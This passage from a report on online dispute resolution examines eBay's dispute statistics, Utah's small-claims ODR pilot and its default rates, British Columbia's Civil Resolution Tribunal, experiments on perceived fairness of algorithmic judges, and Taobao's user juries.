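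In these figures, "resolved" meant that a case had closed, whether or not the parties had agreed. As the figures were repeated, "entirely by software" became "without a mediator or judge", which suggests that two people reached an agreement. Rule's slide lists agreement separately and says only that a majority of cases ended amicably, so software may have closed many millions of cases without any agreement. For example, the tens of millions of unpaid-item cases, which Del Duca and colleagues count as "resolutions", included strikes against buyers who never replied.

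This was a reasonable definition for eBay, which controlled the accounts and, through PayPal, many of the payments. Once eBay had refunded a buyer or recorded a strike, the losing party didn't have to do anything. When a court rules against someone who never replied, however, the claimant often still has to try to collect the money.

### Whether buyers kept trading

Rule had a better measure than closure. In eBay's surveys, buyers who won were satisfied and buyers who lost were not, and he could raise the scores for a while simply by paying more claims. Rule (2013), in *Quantifying the Economic Benefits of Effective Redress*, therefore looked at what buyers did next. His team took several hundred thousand accounts that were active in one month and calculated a ratio for each:

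activity ratio = payments in the three months after ÷ payments in the three months before

| Buyers | Activity ratio |
|---|---|
| Filed no dispute that month | about 108% |
| Filed a dispute | about 114% |
| Won the dispute outright | 114% |
| Settled by agreement with the seller | about 117% |
| Waited more than six weeks for an outcome | lower than for buyers who filed no dispute |

Even buyers who lost their disputes increased their spending more than buyers who had no disputes. The only exception was buyers whose cases were slow, who made up less than 1 percent of the accounts. The benefit was larger for a buyer's first dispute, and it disappeared when buyers went to their credit card company instead.

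Rule concluded that buyers who had seen the process work trusted eBay more. That is plausible, but the data can't establish it. He called the study a backward-looking A/B test, but buyers weren't randomly assigned to have disputes. People whose spending is rising make more purchases that can go wrong, and people who are about to leave eBay may not bother to complain. Either would raise the ratio for buyers who filed, regardless of how good the process was. Rule was running Modria by the time he published, so he had a commercial interest in the result.

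The finding about speed is probably the most useful for a designer, since buyers seem to have tolerated losing better than waiting. But the study followed only buyers, and it compared only those who complained by outcome. It has no figures for sellers who paid refunds or for buyers who received strikes after staying silent.

### How Utah's system works

Utah applied the idea to people who owe money. Its pilot for small claims began in September 2018 under the Utah Supreme Court's *Standing Order No. 13* (2018), which the court revised in 2020 and 2021. A case goes through these steps:

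1. The plaintiff files a sworn statement of the claim and registers online within 7 days. Otherwise the court dismisses the case, though the plaintiff can usually file it again.
2. The plaintiff has the summons delivered to the defendant within 120 days.
3. The defendant has 14 days to register online or to ask for an exemption, for example because she has no internet access.
4. If she does neither, the plaintiff may ask for a default judgment of up to the amount claimed.
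5. If she registers, the court assigns a human facilitator within 7 days. The facilitator has about 14 days to help the parties settle and can extend that time.
6. If they settle, the facilitator can write up the agreement. If they don't, the court holds a trial 7 to 21 days later.

The facilitator works through a chat window, where the parties can reply at any hour. He can't decide the case, but he can ask each side for evidence, ask the defendant what she can afford, and talk to either party privately.

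This stage is very valuable to a defendant who admits the debt, because the facilitator can help her agree to instalments. A judge at trial can't order a payment plan, according to *Small Claims*, the Utah Courts' guide for the public. A defendant who owes the money must pay all of it, and the plaintiff can take it from her wages if she doesn't. But she meets the facilitator only after she has registered, so he can't help people who are about to lose by default.

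### Whether defaults fell or rose

The first official figures were encouraging. Constandinos Himonas, the Utah Supreme Court justice who led the project, presented them at a conference in May 2019, eight months after the launch. Vogt reported that the default rate had fallen from 71 to 54 percent, and that the share of defendants who engaged with their case had risen from 14 to 25 percent. Himonas also said that only 10 people had opted out, which he took as a sign that people wanted the online process. This is weak evidence, because defendants who don't know the system exists can't opt out of it.

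The National Center for State Courts then evaluated the pilot. A summary reposted by the ADR Institute of Canada lists lower default rates first among the programme's objectives. The Center's announcement of the results in December 2020 reported fewer in-person hearings, faster cases and frequent use outside court hours, but gave no default rate. Cases may have been faster partly because of default judgments, since a plaintiff can ask for judgment if the defendant hasn't responded after 14 days, without waiting for a hearing date.

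Utah's courts had also asked the University of Arizona to watch people use the system. *The Utah Online Dispute Resolution Platform* (Butler, Mauet and colleagues, 2020) reports on tests with sixteen low-income people in Arizona who resembled typical borrowers. Their tasks included understanding the summons, getting from the paper to the website on a phone, registering, and negotiating a payment plan. Some used the existing site and others a redesigned version. Those who used the existing site had serious difficulty at several points between the summons and the settlement. A test with sixteen people can't show how many real defendants failed to get past the paperwork. But these participants knew they were supposed to reach the website, and many people sued by lenders don't know that.

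*Payday Lenders Are Big Winners in Utah’s Chatroom Justice Program*, a 2022 investigation by the technology news outlet The Markup, describes the case of Samantha Thompson, whom a lender sued over a small loan. The summons gave no hearing date. The instruction to register was in the middle of the third of five pages, followed by a case-sensitive web address of 55 characters. She missed the instruction. Four weeks later she had a judgment against her for $671.42 plus $324 in court fees, and the lender could take the money from her wages.

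The Markup also analysed court records and found that in the West Valley City Justice Court, the share of cases ending in default judgment rose from about 43 percent in the two years before ODR to 59 percent in the two and a half years after. At the old rate, the court would have issued 603 fewer default judgments. Five payday lenders had filed 83 percent of the cases. In Orem, the only other court with enough data, the default rate fell slightly.

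| Source | Court | Before ODR | With ODR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Himonas, May 2019 | The pilot court | 71% | 54% |
| The Markup, data to January 2021 | West Valley City | 43% | 59% |
| The Markup, data to January 2021 | Orem | 51% | 46% |

Himonas and The Markup were evidently describing the same court, since only one court was running the pilot in May 2019 and West Valley City had been using it since September 2018. Their figures for the period with ODR differ by only 5 points, but those for the period before it differ by 28, which is why one found an improvement and the other a deterioration.

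Vogt doesn't explain in the article how the court arrived at 71 percent. The figure is close to one that Butler and colleagues cite for debt collection suits nationally, more than 70 percent of which ended in default over the previous decade. The court may have counted only debt cases, or every defendant who failed to appear. The Markup counted how all small claims ended and published its data and method, so its baseline is more trustworthy.

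The 54 percent default rate may also have been too low. Because plaintiffs have 120 days to deliver the summons, many of the cases filed in the first eight months could not yet have reached a default. If the court divided defaults by all cases filed, these unfinished cases would have lowered the rate.

The Markup's comparison also has weaknesses. It compares two periods in a single court, and the later one includes the first ten months of the pandemic. The small improvement in Orem is a reason not to assume that ODR raises defaults everywhere.

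In West Valley City, the system probably made it easier for experienced plaintiffs to win without a response. The default rate for suits by lenders and other businesses rose from 46 to 62 percent, while the rate for suits by individuals stayed at about one in five. If both groups of defendants received the same confusing summons, the summons can't fully explain the rise. Under the standing order, the plaintiff has to ask for a default, and The Markup found dozens of cases in which payday lenders had asked immediately after the 14 days ran out. A company with hundreds of cases learns to do this routinely, but someone suing a neighbour for the first time may not.

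The owner of the company that sued Thompson disagreed. She thought ODR favoured defendants, who no longer had to miss work, and said she had accepted payment plans of as little as $10 a month. But her company's default rate had risen from 49 to 65 percent. Borrowers who logged in may have got better terms while more borrowers lost without taking part.

### Counting participation, settlement, default and compliance

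Early data from the pilot courts show how a good settlement rate can hide poor participation. According to the Resolution Systems Institute, only 36 percent of defendants registered. Half of their cases ended in a settlement or were dropped by the plaintiff, but that is only 18 of every 100 defendants. Another 64 never registered, and if they lost by default and didn't challenge the judgment, an acceptance rate would count them all as having accepted it.

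A designer can avoid this confusion by reporting four measures, each with its own denominator:

| Measure | What to count | Divide by |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Defendants who register or reply | Defendants who received the claim |
| Settlement | Agreements between the parties, without dropped cases | Cases in which both sides took part |
| Default | Rulings against defendants who didn't respond | Defendants who received the claim |
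| Compliance | Agreements and rulings that the losing side carried out on time | Agreements and rulings that have fallen due |

(An opt-in service such as the AI Arbitrator can avoid most defaults, but it has to persuade people to join.)

Compliance with settlements gets the least attention. The objectives for the Utah evaluation included more paid judgments and fewer enforcement actions, but neither Himonas's figures nor The Markup's cover whether anyone paid. If a defendant agrees to pay $10 a month and stops in the third month, Utah's rules let the creditor ask for a judgment for the balance. The court enters the judgment unless she objects within 14 days.

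More participation isn't always better for the defendant. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Utah Is Using Data to Drive Debt Litigation Reform* (2022) cites a Utah Bar Foundation analysis, which found that defendants who respond to a suit often end up owing far more than the original debt because of lawyers' fees and damages. In Utah's district courts, which handle larger claims, the median judgment in debt cases was 32 percent higher than the amount first claimed. Himonas reported that even in the ODR pilot, the average settlement was 5 percent higher than the claim. These figures don't prove that responding costs defendants money, because those who respond may have larger or more complicated debts. Still, someone who knows that she owes $600 may have a sensible reason to stay silent. An operator should check what people who log in end up paying before it urges more people to do so.

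### Utah since 2022

The Arizona team recommended in September 2020 that the court put the ODR instructions where defendants would see them first. The State Justice Institute's *Utah Pilots ODR in Select Courts for Small Claims Caseload*, a summary by the body that funded the evaluation, notes that the evaluators also advised the courts to consult the Arizona findings before expanding statewide. Utah issued a new summons in February 2022 with a shorter web address, a QR code and a telephone number for the court, but the first mention of ODR was still on the third page.

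The programme kept growing. The Markup counted 29 courthouses in 2022, and the judiciary's website listed 48 courts in November 2026. The maximum claim has risen from $11,000 in 2019 to $20,000. Defendants still have 14 days to register. According to the website, they will otherwise "lose automatically", and they must type their name exactly as it appears on the summons, even if the plaintiff misspelled it. Parties who register can now agree to talk to a mediator by video instead of using the chat.

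*A Continuum of UX Innovation in Utah*, by Innovation for Justice, the programme that ran the Arizona tests, concludes that Utah had lower participation and fewer resolved cases than it had expected. The Utah Supreme Court has since set up a committee on courts with large volumes of filings. The agenda in the court's *High Volume Case Filings* (2026) includes draft rule changes and proposals to remove obstacles for people who face debt suits without a lawyer.

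KSL's *Debt collection lawsuits surging in Utah* reports 76,006 debt suits in 2025, 23 percent more than in 2019. Most consumer-debt cases in the state still end in default, according to KSL's *A rising number of Utahns are being sued over outstanding consumer debt* (2026). Both reports cover debt cases across Utah's courts, so they can't show whether the new summons helped. Comparing default rates in West Valley City before and after February 2022 would be an inexpensive way to find out.

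### British Columbia's tribunal

British Columbia has had more success in getting people to respond. The Civil Resolution Tribunal takes small claims of up to 5,000 Canadian dollars, disputes in condominiums, and some claims about vehicle accidents and intimate images. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *2024/2025 Annual Report* (2025) records 8,806 new claims in the year to March 2025. The cases that closed that year, at any stage from online negotiation to a tribunal member's ruling, ended as follows:

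| Outcome | Small claims | All claims |
|---|---|---|
| Settled or withdrawn | 2,196 (47%) | 3,740 (54%) |
| Default, or a party broke the rules | 1,044 (22%) | 1,097 (16%) |
| Final decision by a tribunal member | 1,081 (23%) | 1,598 (23%) |
| Tribunal refused to accept or resolve the claim | 394 (8%) | 493 (7%) |
| Total | 4,715 | 6,928 |

The tribunal could report a figure similar to eBay's by saying that 77 percent of its disputes closed without a final decision. That figure would include defaults and claims the tribunal refused to hear, as well as agreements.

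The largest category is also hard to interpret, because the tribunal counts settlements and withdrawals together and doesn't report at which stage people settled. Many claimants withdraw because the other side has paid. Others may have tired of waiting, since the average case took 277 days, up from 150 two years earlier. People used the Solution Explorer, the software at the start of the process, 35,146 times, and about a quarter of those sessions led to a claim. Some of the other users surely solved the problem themselves, and the tribunal suggests that many did, but the tool is anonymous, so the tribunal can't distinguish them from people who gave up.

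Defaults and rule-breaking together fell from 39 percent of small claims in 2018/19 to 22 percent in 2024/25. The tribunal says it worked to improve response rates but doesn't identify which change helped. Responding is easier than in Utah because a respondent can reply online for free, or by post, by telephone, or in person at 65 government offices, and the tribunal offers free interpretation by telephone. More than 99 percent of participants used the online service, so the other routes may matter mostly to a small group who would otherwise not respond.

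A human tribunal member decides every default case in British Columbia, but this is only a limited safeguard because she hears from one side and will generally assume that the silent party is liable. She can reject a claim that makes no sense on its face, but she can't find out, for example, that the respondent already paid the bill.

A respondent who doesn't reply may not know about the claim, and can ask the tribunal to cancel the default decision. In 2024/25 the tribunal ruled on 83 requests to cancel default and rule-breaking decisions and granted 73 (88 percent), usually because the respondent had never received the notice of the claim. There were about 13 times as many such decisions as requests, and nobody knows how many of the people who didn't ask had also never received the notice.

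### Court challenges and satisfaction surveys

A party who took part and lost can ask the Supreme Court of British Columbia for judicial review. In 2024/25 there were 33 applications, equal to about 2 percent of the 1,598 final decisions. Small claims accounted for 18 of the applications and 1,081 of the decisions.

These rates are low, but judicial review is a demanding and limited remedy. A contractor who had lost a $3,000 dispute over a ceiling complained that the homeowner had not let his expert inspect it. The court dismissed the challenge because the contractor had never asked the tribunal to order an inspection and the decision was not unreasonable. The court sent a condominium dispute back because the tribunal had not properly considered whether it needed to hear the parties speak. The province's Court of Appeal also overturned a ruling that an inflatable hot tub was "patio furniture".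 Few people with a claim under $5,000 will go to that much trouble, so the rate is a poor measure of how many losing parties thought the tribunal was wrong.

The tribunal's surveys provide more direct but limited evidence. In 2024/25, 80 percent of participants who replied felt that the tribunal had treated them fairly, down from 84 percent two years earlier. Only 51 percent thought it had handled the dispute in a timely way, down from 67 percent. The tribunal sent about 11,000 invitations and received 487 replies, a response rate of 4 percent. About 71 percent of the replies came from people who had brought a claim, and 20 percent, fewer than 100 people in the year, came from people responding to one. The tribunal also invited people who had lost by default, but the published results don't show their answers separately.

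The tribunal also publishes results each month. With an average of about 41 replies, a monthly fairness score of 80 percent has a margin of error of roughly 12 points either way, even if the people who reply are typical. A fall from 85 to 75 percent from one month to the next could easily be chance. Parties whose cases are waiting for a final decision answer the survey before they know who won, which avoids part of the problem that Rule found at eBay, where satisfaction mostly reflected the outcome. Experiments are still a much better guide to what makes a process seem fair.

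### Reaching people before the deadline

These three systems involve a human third party at different points. On eBay, the buyer and seller negotiate without one. Buyers who settled this way increased their spending most, so a mediator may add little when the sum is small, the platform can move the money, and the seller wants to protect their reputation.

In Utah, the facilitator seems to contribute most by arranging terms that a judge can't order. It is unclear how often a settlement depends on him, because the parties may also settle without him and no published comparison separates settlements reached with his help from those reached without it. In British Columbia, participants praise the case managers in their comments for explaining the process and keeping it moving, and 93 percent of those surveyed called the staff professional. This help is expensive. The tribunal spends about 2,100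 Canadian dollars on the average dispute, though less on small claims, and it blames its delays on a shortage of staff.

Human help would probably do more good before a default than after both parties have logged in. A court could test this by having someone phone a random half of the defendants who miss the deadline, before it grants a default judgment. The caller would only need to confirm that the defendant had received the claim, explain how to respond, and offer a few more days. The court could then compare how many people in each half responded, what they ended up owing, and whether they paid. The Markup's figures imply about 2,200 default judgments in West Valley City over 28 months, so even calling all of these defendants would have meant fewer than 20 calls a week.

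## Giving parties a process they see as fair

Perceived fairness is how fair parties or observers say a process or outcome is. Operators struggle to measure it with surveys because few people reply and winners tend to rate the process more favorably. Researchers avoid both problems by asking people to rate an invented case. Every participant reads about the same outcome, but the researchers randomly vary one feature of the process between participants, so they can attribute a difference in ratings to that feature.

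Experiments of this kind have tested four features a designer can add: a hearing, reasons, a human decider and a right to contest the decision. The evidence is strongest for giving parties reasons specific to their own case. A hearing also helps, while the results for human involvement and appeals are more mixed.

### A smudge on a camera lens

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) used a dispute that could easily reach an ODR platform. John Smith buys a $2,500 camera online and finds a smudge on the lens. The retailer refuses a refund, and he loses the arbitration that its terms require. In two other versions, a criminal court either refuses John bail or gives him the maximum sentence for manslaughter.

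In September 2020, 1,710 Americans each read one version. Three details varied at random:

- **Decider.** A human or an algorithm made the decision. The text described both as highly competent.
- **Hearing.** John either could or could not present his case in person. With the algorithm, this meant speaking to a computer that transcribed his words.
- **Interpretability.** The reasoning either followed a flowchart that anyone could retrace or was too complex to describe simply.

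Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. The algorithm scored 0.47 points lower than the human on average. A hearing and an interpretable decision each added about 0.3 points.

The gap was 0.35 points for the camera, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the prison sentence. The differences between these gaps could easily be due to chance, so they are weak evidence that people mind an algorithm less when only a camera is at stake.

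The type of case mattered more than the type of decider. A human arbitrator who refused the refund scored about 3.6, while an algorithm that imposed the maximum sentence scored about 4.4. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may trust private arbitration less than public courts, though they did not set out to test this. Readers may also have thought John was right about the camera. Either way, customers may still dislike the process if a retailer replaces its AI arbitrator with a human one.

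### What a hearing adds

The second experiment, in March 2021, used only the bail case and 5,086 people, enough to check whether a hearing helps an algorithm as much as it helps a human. The gap this time was 0.58 points. The published estimates give these average ratings:

| Decider | No hearing | Hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Human judge | 4.59 | 4.95 |
| Algorithm | 4.08 | 4.30 |

A hearing raised the ratings of both, so people saw some value in speaking to a machine. But it did not narrow the gap between the two, which was 0.52 points without a hearing and 0.65 with one. The change in the gap was not statistically significant. Interpretability also raised both ratings without narrowing the gap.

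The claim that a hearing and an interpretable decision can close the gap between algorithms and humans depends on an uneven comparison between an algorithm with both features and a human with neither. On average, a hearing added 0.29 points and an interpretable decision added 0.30, which together roughly equal the gap of 0.58, so the two scored about the same. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting".

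In small claims, the human alternative to software may often be someone who reads the file for a few minutes and never hears from the parties. Software could offer every party a hearing, at any hour, for very little money. But an operator that already provides human hearings and clear decisions would make its process seem less fair by automating them.

Chen and colleagues also asked participants what they believed about the decider. Doubts about the algorithm's accuracy accounted for 29 percent of the gap and doubts about its thoroughness for 27 percent. The belief that it understood John's perspective less well accounted for 12 percent, and the feeling that he had less chance to speak accounted for only 2 percent. They conclude that the gap may shrink as algorithms prove more accurate.

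That is possible, but the percentages depend on strong assumptions. Someone who simply dislikes algorithms may rate them lower on every question, which would make doubts about accuracy look like a cause of the dislike. Participants also doubted the algorithm even after reading that it was very accurate, so publishing good test results may not persuade many people. But the experiments took place before ChatGPT, when few participants had had a useful conversation with a machine, so the gap could well be different now.

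### Reasons about the case itself

In the camera experiment, participants read that John could follow the reasoning, but they never saw it themselves. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested actual reasons with 4,250 people in Germany. Each participant read about three people who had made requests to a public authority: an asylum seeker who wanted to move nearer to his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place, and a student who wanted to join a master's course.

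The authority's letter either carried an official's signature or stated that the decision was fully automated. It also gave one of five levels of explanation. In the daycare case, for example, the mother received a refusal with one of the following:

1. No reason.
2. A statement that the authority had followed the "applicable regulations".
3. The general criteria for allocating places.
4. The criteria and the cause, which was that the centres she had chosen were full.
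5. The criteria and what would have changed the result, which was that she could have had an offer if she had considered centres farther away.

Participants rated fairness from 1 to 7. The table shows how each letter scored compared with a human decision that gave no reason, after adjusting for participants' age, gender, education and parenthood:

| Explanation | Human decision | Automated decision |
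|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.58 |
| "Applicable regulations" | +0.40 | −0.28 |
| General criteria | +0.34 | −0.10 |
| Criteria and cause | +0.82 | +0.64 |
| Criteria and what would have changed the result | +0.74 | +0.53 |

Specific reasons helped the automated decisions most, cutting the gap between them and human decisions from 0.58 points to about 0.2. An automated letter with a specific reason also scored well above a human letter with none. The gap nearly disappeared in the university case and shrank in the daycare case.

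This result is better for automation than that of the bail experiment, where interpretability did not change the gap. The most likely explanation is that people respond more to a reason than to being told that one exists. But this is a guess, because the countries and the cases also differed.

A platform can apply the finding easily. eBay could tell the buyer whose $60 lamp never arrived that the carrier scanned the parcel in her postcode on 4 May, instead of telling her that the seller has provided valid proof of delivery. It could add that she would get a refund if the carrier confirmed that the parcel had gone to another address. Participants rated the two kinds of specific reason about equally overall, so an operator can choose on practical grounds. The second has the advantage of telling the losing party what evidence to look for.

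### A human check or a right to appeal

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, come closest to comparing AI alone, AI with human review and AI with an appeal in a single experiment. Their 267 participants read about Kim, who applies to a bank for a loan and receives a rejection a few hours later. In some versions software handled everything, and in others a bank employee also looked at cases in which the software had low confidence. Separately, Kim had one of three options:

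- no appeal;
- an appeal with objections and new information, which the original system would consider;
- an appeal to a person new to the case, who would decide again on the same information.

The versions also varied in whether the bank explained the rejection and whether Kim wanted the money for a home or a holiday.

Explanations improved participants' ratings of the information Kim received. A right to appeal improved their ratings of the procedure, and the kind of appeal made little difference. The employee's check had no detectable effect. The researchers calculated that the data were about seven times as likely if the check had no effect as if it had one. If anything, participants thought the check made the process slightly less consistent and more open to bias.

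With only about 130 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect. The result also may not apply to an arbitrator who must sign every award, because the employee had a much smaller role and saw only the uncertain cases.

In the written comments, however, 75 of the 267 participants asked for more human involvement, whether or not their version already included some. Another common comment was that automation made the process quick.

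The appeal convinced participants that the bank could correct a mistake, but not that Kim had a say. On a scale from −3 to 3, their ratings of Kim's opportunity to express her views rose from −1.84 without an appeal to −0.81 and −0.65 with the two kinds of appeal, but stayed negative. A designer who wants parties to feel heard probably needs to let them give their views before the first decision.

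Other experiments vary the human's role more widely. Yurrita and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues in which a person supervised every decision, by Nagtegaal on managers' decisions about public employees, and by Vaccaro and colleagues on different designs for appeals. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, compared four arrangements, from fully human to fully automated, for policing, school admissions and the placement of refugees. Barysė and Sarel (2023), in *Algorithms in the court*, summarise their results. Side by side, the findings are as follows:

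| Addition to an automated decision | Effect on perceived fairness | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Employee checks uncertain cases | None detected | Yurrita and colleagues |
| Person supervises every decision | None detected | Wang and colleagues |
| Person and algorithm decide together about public employees | Can increase it | Nagtegaal |
| High human involvement in public decisions | Increases it, to a level above that of purely human decisions | Hermstrüwer and Langenbach |
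| Appeal to the same system with new information | Increases it | Yurrita and colleagues |
| Appeal to a new person | Increases it by a similar amount | Yurrita and colleagues |
| Several appeal designs | None detected | Vaccaro and colleagues |

The results for human involvement are inconsistent, perhaps because people give credit for what they can see the human do. High involvement scored well in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's work, but an employee who might never see the file made no difference to Kim's case.

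Perceived fairness may also depend on which part of the work the human does. Barysė and Sarel asked 296 people how much automation would give the fairest result at each stage of a court case. Respondents favoured a moderate amount for gathering information, and less for analysing it, choosing the outcome and carrying out the decision. Those who worked in law wanted even less automation in the last stage, which includes writing the judgment. The AAA's AI Arbitrator partly conflicts with these preferences, because the software analyses the arguments and writes the first draft. Lawyers, who often advise clients on whether to opt in, may therefore be harder to persuade than the clients themselves.

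*Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) found that the human decision-maker's profile also affected perceived fairness, by changing how able and honest the person seemed. An operator could therefore give the reviewer's name and qualifications and state what she checked, but it should do so only if she really checked it. None of these fairness ratings show whether reviewers catch errors.

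### Which disputes people would give to AI

Fujita and Watamura (2026), in *Psychological features of dispute content and public acceptance of AI*, asked people in Japan whether an AI or a human should decide each of 46 disputes. The first study had 1,384 participants, who answered on a scale from 1 (definitely AI) to 4 (definitely human). The second had 596 and a scale from 1 to 5, with 3 meaning neither. These are some of the average scores:

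| Dispute | First study (neutral point 2.5) | Second study (neutral point 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Online purchase never arrived | 2.54 | 2.31 |
| Product differs from its advertisement | 2.56 | 2.42 |
| Goods bought in person are worse than described | 2.77 | 2.70 |
| Employer dismissed someone illegally | 2.80 | 2.71 |
| Divorce | 3.06 | 3.23 |
| Custody of children | 3.00 | 3.24 |

The answers fell into two groups. Participants were more willing to let AI decide what Fujita and Watamura call institutional disputes, which involve companies, contracts and regulations, than interpersonal disputes, such as those about families and violence. In the first study, the averages were 2.65 for institutional disputes and 2.89 for interpersonal ones.

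Non-delivery was among the disputes that participants were readiest to give to AI. Complaints about quality scored higher when the buyer had met the seller, which suggests that a face-to-face sale makes a dispute feel more personal. (It may also be that participants thought a person would be better at judging quality.)

Participants in the first study preferred humans overall, even for institutional disputes, though only just for non-delivery. The paper reports the same preference in the second study, but it treats 2.5 as the neutral point when it was 3. Measured against 3, participants leaned towards AI in 43 of the 46 disputes, including murder. The exceptions were divorce, custody and helping someone to commit suicide. The paper's averages for the two groups in this study, 2.67 and 3.12, are also about 0.2 higher than the scores for the individual disputes imply, so the individual scores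 are safer to rely on.

The apparently strong support for AI judges may partly reflect the second study's unusual sample. The researchers excluded 67 percent of recruits because they failed attention or comprehension checks. Those who remained were older on average and more often women. The two studies also used different scales and samples, so they can't show whether opinion in Japan has moved towards AI.

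The second study also tested emotion. Participants read that the disputes were either common or rare, and either full of personal suffering or calm and factual. When the disputes were common, the emotional description moved women's average score from about 2.4 to 2.8, towards preferring a human judge. Men's average score moved slightly the other way. When the disputes were rare, emotion made no clear difference.

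This result is fragile. It was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044), and the effect disappeared when the researchers put back the people who had failed comprehension questions about the description they had just read. Excluding those people meant that the four groups were no longer truly random, and they ended up very unequal in size (206, 124, 141 and 125).

*Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms* also gives some support for the role of emotion. In its first experiment, with about 600 participants, people trusted a human judge more than an algorithm, by about half a standard deviation. Their trust in the algorithm fell further when the case was emotionally complex, but not when it was technically complex. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes an American study by Kim and Peng that also found a general preference for human judges. Members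 of racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than the majority did, possibly because they have less confidence in human judges.

The relationship between the parties may be a better basis than the amount of money for assigning cases to a person or an algorithm. Two neighbours in a condominium fighting over $60 may want a person to decide, while a customer with a $2,000 claim against an airline may not care. But individuals often differ from the average. In the second Japanese study, people's general expectations of AI predicted their answers far better than their personality did. An operator should ask its own users what they prefer, and ask again as they get used to AI.

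### Losing your own case

Nearly all of these participants were reading about someone else, and the camera and loan experiments described only people who lost. This allows a clean comparison, but it doesn't show how winners react or how people feel when they lose their own money.

Outcomes seem to influence very strongly how parties react, as they did in eBay's surveys. Pfeuffer reports an experiment with 929 people that varied the outcome, the transparency and the type of task. A favourable outcome was the strongest single predictor of whether an AI's decision seemed fair. A better explanation will therefore probably not make losers as content as winners.

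People can also choose one kind of decision-maker and then prefer the decisions of another. *Ruled by robots* (2024) describes an online experiment on redistributing money. Over 60 percent of participants preferred an algorithm to a human decision-maker, but they rated the humans' decisions more favourably. Their ratings mostly followed their own financial interests and ideas of fairness. In a service that both sides must opt into, a party may therefore choose AI and still resent its award, so high uptake is weak evidence that people will be satisfied with the results.

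The research also covers a narrow range of people and cases. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 studies, 23 of them from the United States, and found that criminal justice was the most common subject. The German and Japanese experiments have since widened the range, but most of this research still examines situations very different from that of a seller who loses a refund claim on a marketplace.

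### Seeming fair and being right

Ratings can also go up for bad reasons. In the German experiment, the statement that the authority had followed the "applicable regulations" raised the ratings of both human and automated decisions, even though it gave the applicant no information. When a human refused the student's application, that statement raised ratings as much as a specific reason did.

An operator could exploit this. Chen and colleagues warn of long hearings that never change the outcome and of soothing but false explanations. Language models make both easy to produce, since they can write a respectable ruling for either side of a dispute, as Gradoni and Magnini found. Participants in these experiments couldn't check whether the decisions were right, and a wrong decision explained in a good letter might well have scored just as highly.

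Specific reasons do have one advantage over empty ones, which is that the losing party can check them. If the letter says that the carrier scanned the parcel in her postcode on 4 May, the buyer can ask the carrier which door the driver went to. If it cites only the applicable regulations, she has nothing to dispute. An operator that wants the extra trust without misleading anyone should give reasons that mention the evidence and come from the record used to decide the case. Similarly, hearings should sometimes change outcomes, because otherwise they waste the parties' time.

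### Whether perceived fairness makes people comply

The usual argument for considering perceived fairness as well as accuracy is that people obey decisions more readily when they think the process was fair. Chen and colleagues and Henning and Langenbach both base this claim on research by the psychologist Tom Tyler. AI judges may be cheaper, but the savings could disappear if people ignore their rulings.

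The reply is reasonable, but these experiments don't test it, because they measured ratings and participants had no ruling to obey. It is unclear whether differences of 0.3 or 0.5 points on a 7-point scale would change what people do.

Perceived fairness probably matters most when the loser has the money and the operator has no easy way to take it. eBay can move the money itself, so a loser who thinks the process was unfair can't simply refuse to pay, though she can stop using the site. In Utah's small claims courts, a defendant who agrees to pay $10 a month has to make each payment herself, and her view of the process could affect whether she does, as could losing her job.

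An operator can test whether giving specific reasons makes losing parties more likely to pay. It would decide cases as usual, then send a randomly chosen half of the losing parties a letter with specific reasons and the other half the current letter. After 30 days, it would compare how many in each group had paid. If 60 percent currently pay within that time, it would need about 1,500 cases in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 65 percent.

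It should also count appeals, but fewer appeals could mean two things. Better letters may help people who were rightly refused accept the decision, or they may discourage people from challenging a mistake. To tell the difference, someone who hasn't seen the letters would have to decide a random sample of the unappealed cases again and compare how many errors each group left unchallenged.

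## Using panels of platform users as judges

Taobao's Public Jury let users decide disputes. According to Liu's *You Be the Judge*, the former employee who designed it said that many disputes were too complex for Taobao to settle alone, and that the company thought involving users would be fairer than relying on its own staff. The designer said the number of disputes was not the main reason for creating the jury.

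In such a system, software assigns the cases and counts the votes, and a professional reviews the verdict only if a party asks. The main protection against mistakes is therefore the number of jurors. That protection is weak if jurors tend to make the same mistakes, a problem that panels of AI models also had.

### How a case reached Taobao's jury

Suppose a buyer complains that a lamp is not the colour shown in the seller's photographs, and the seller refuses a refund. The buyer could take the complaint to Taobao and choose whether its customer service staff or the jury would decide it.

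Kwan, Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Crowd-Judging on Two-Sided Platforms*, describe Taobao's crowd-judging procedure, using the platform's data and interviews with its employees. Jurors were volunteers who had held an account for more than a year, had a good credit record and had passed an exam on the type of case. The software shuffled cases into batches and sent them to randomly chosen jurors. Each juror saw the evidence, such as photos, delivery receipts and chat histories, but not the parties' names or addresses. Jurors could not talk to the parties or to one another. They earned 10 experience points per dispute, whichever way they voted.

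In most of the cases in the study, the first side to get seven votes won, so 7 to 13 jurors voted. At other times Taobao required 16 votes, which could take up to 31 jurors. Taobao then enforced the verdict by freezing the payment or taking money from the seller's deposit.

Liu writes that jurors had 48 hours to vote, but *Self-Regulatory ODR in China's e-Commerce Market* (Lin, 2025) records that Taobao extended the limit to 168 hours in March 2015. Most cases took far less time. Kwan and colleagues report a median of 40 minutes from submission to verdict when seven votes were enough and 22 hours when 16 were needed. Customer service usually took three to four days.

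The sources disagree about whether verdicts could be appealed. Lin, citing rules from 2014, describes them as final, while Liu and Kwan and colleagues say that a dissatisfied party could ask Taobao's staff to re-examine the case. The rules may have changed in between. The data include fewer than 100 appeals in more than 600,000 cases. Losing parties can't have been very content, since sellers often complained that buyers dominated the juries. With so few appeals, staff had almost no chance to find the juries' mistakes.

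### Sixteen million cases

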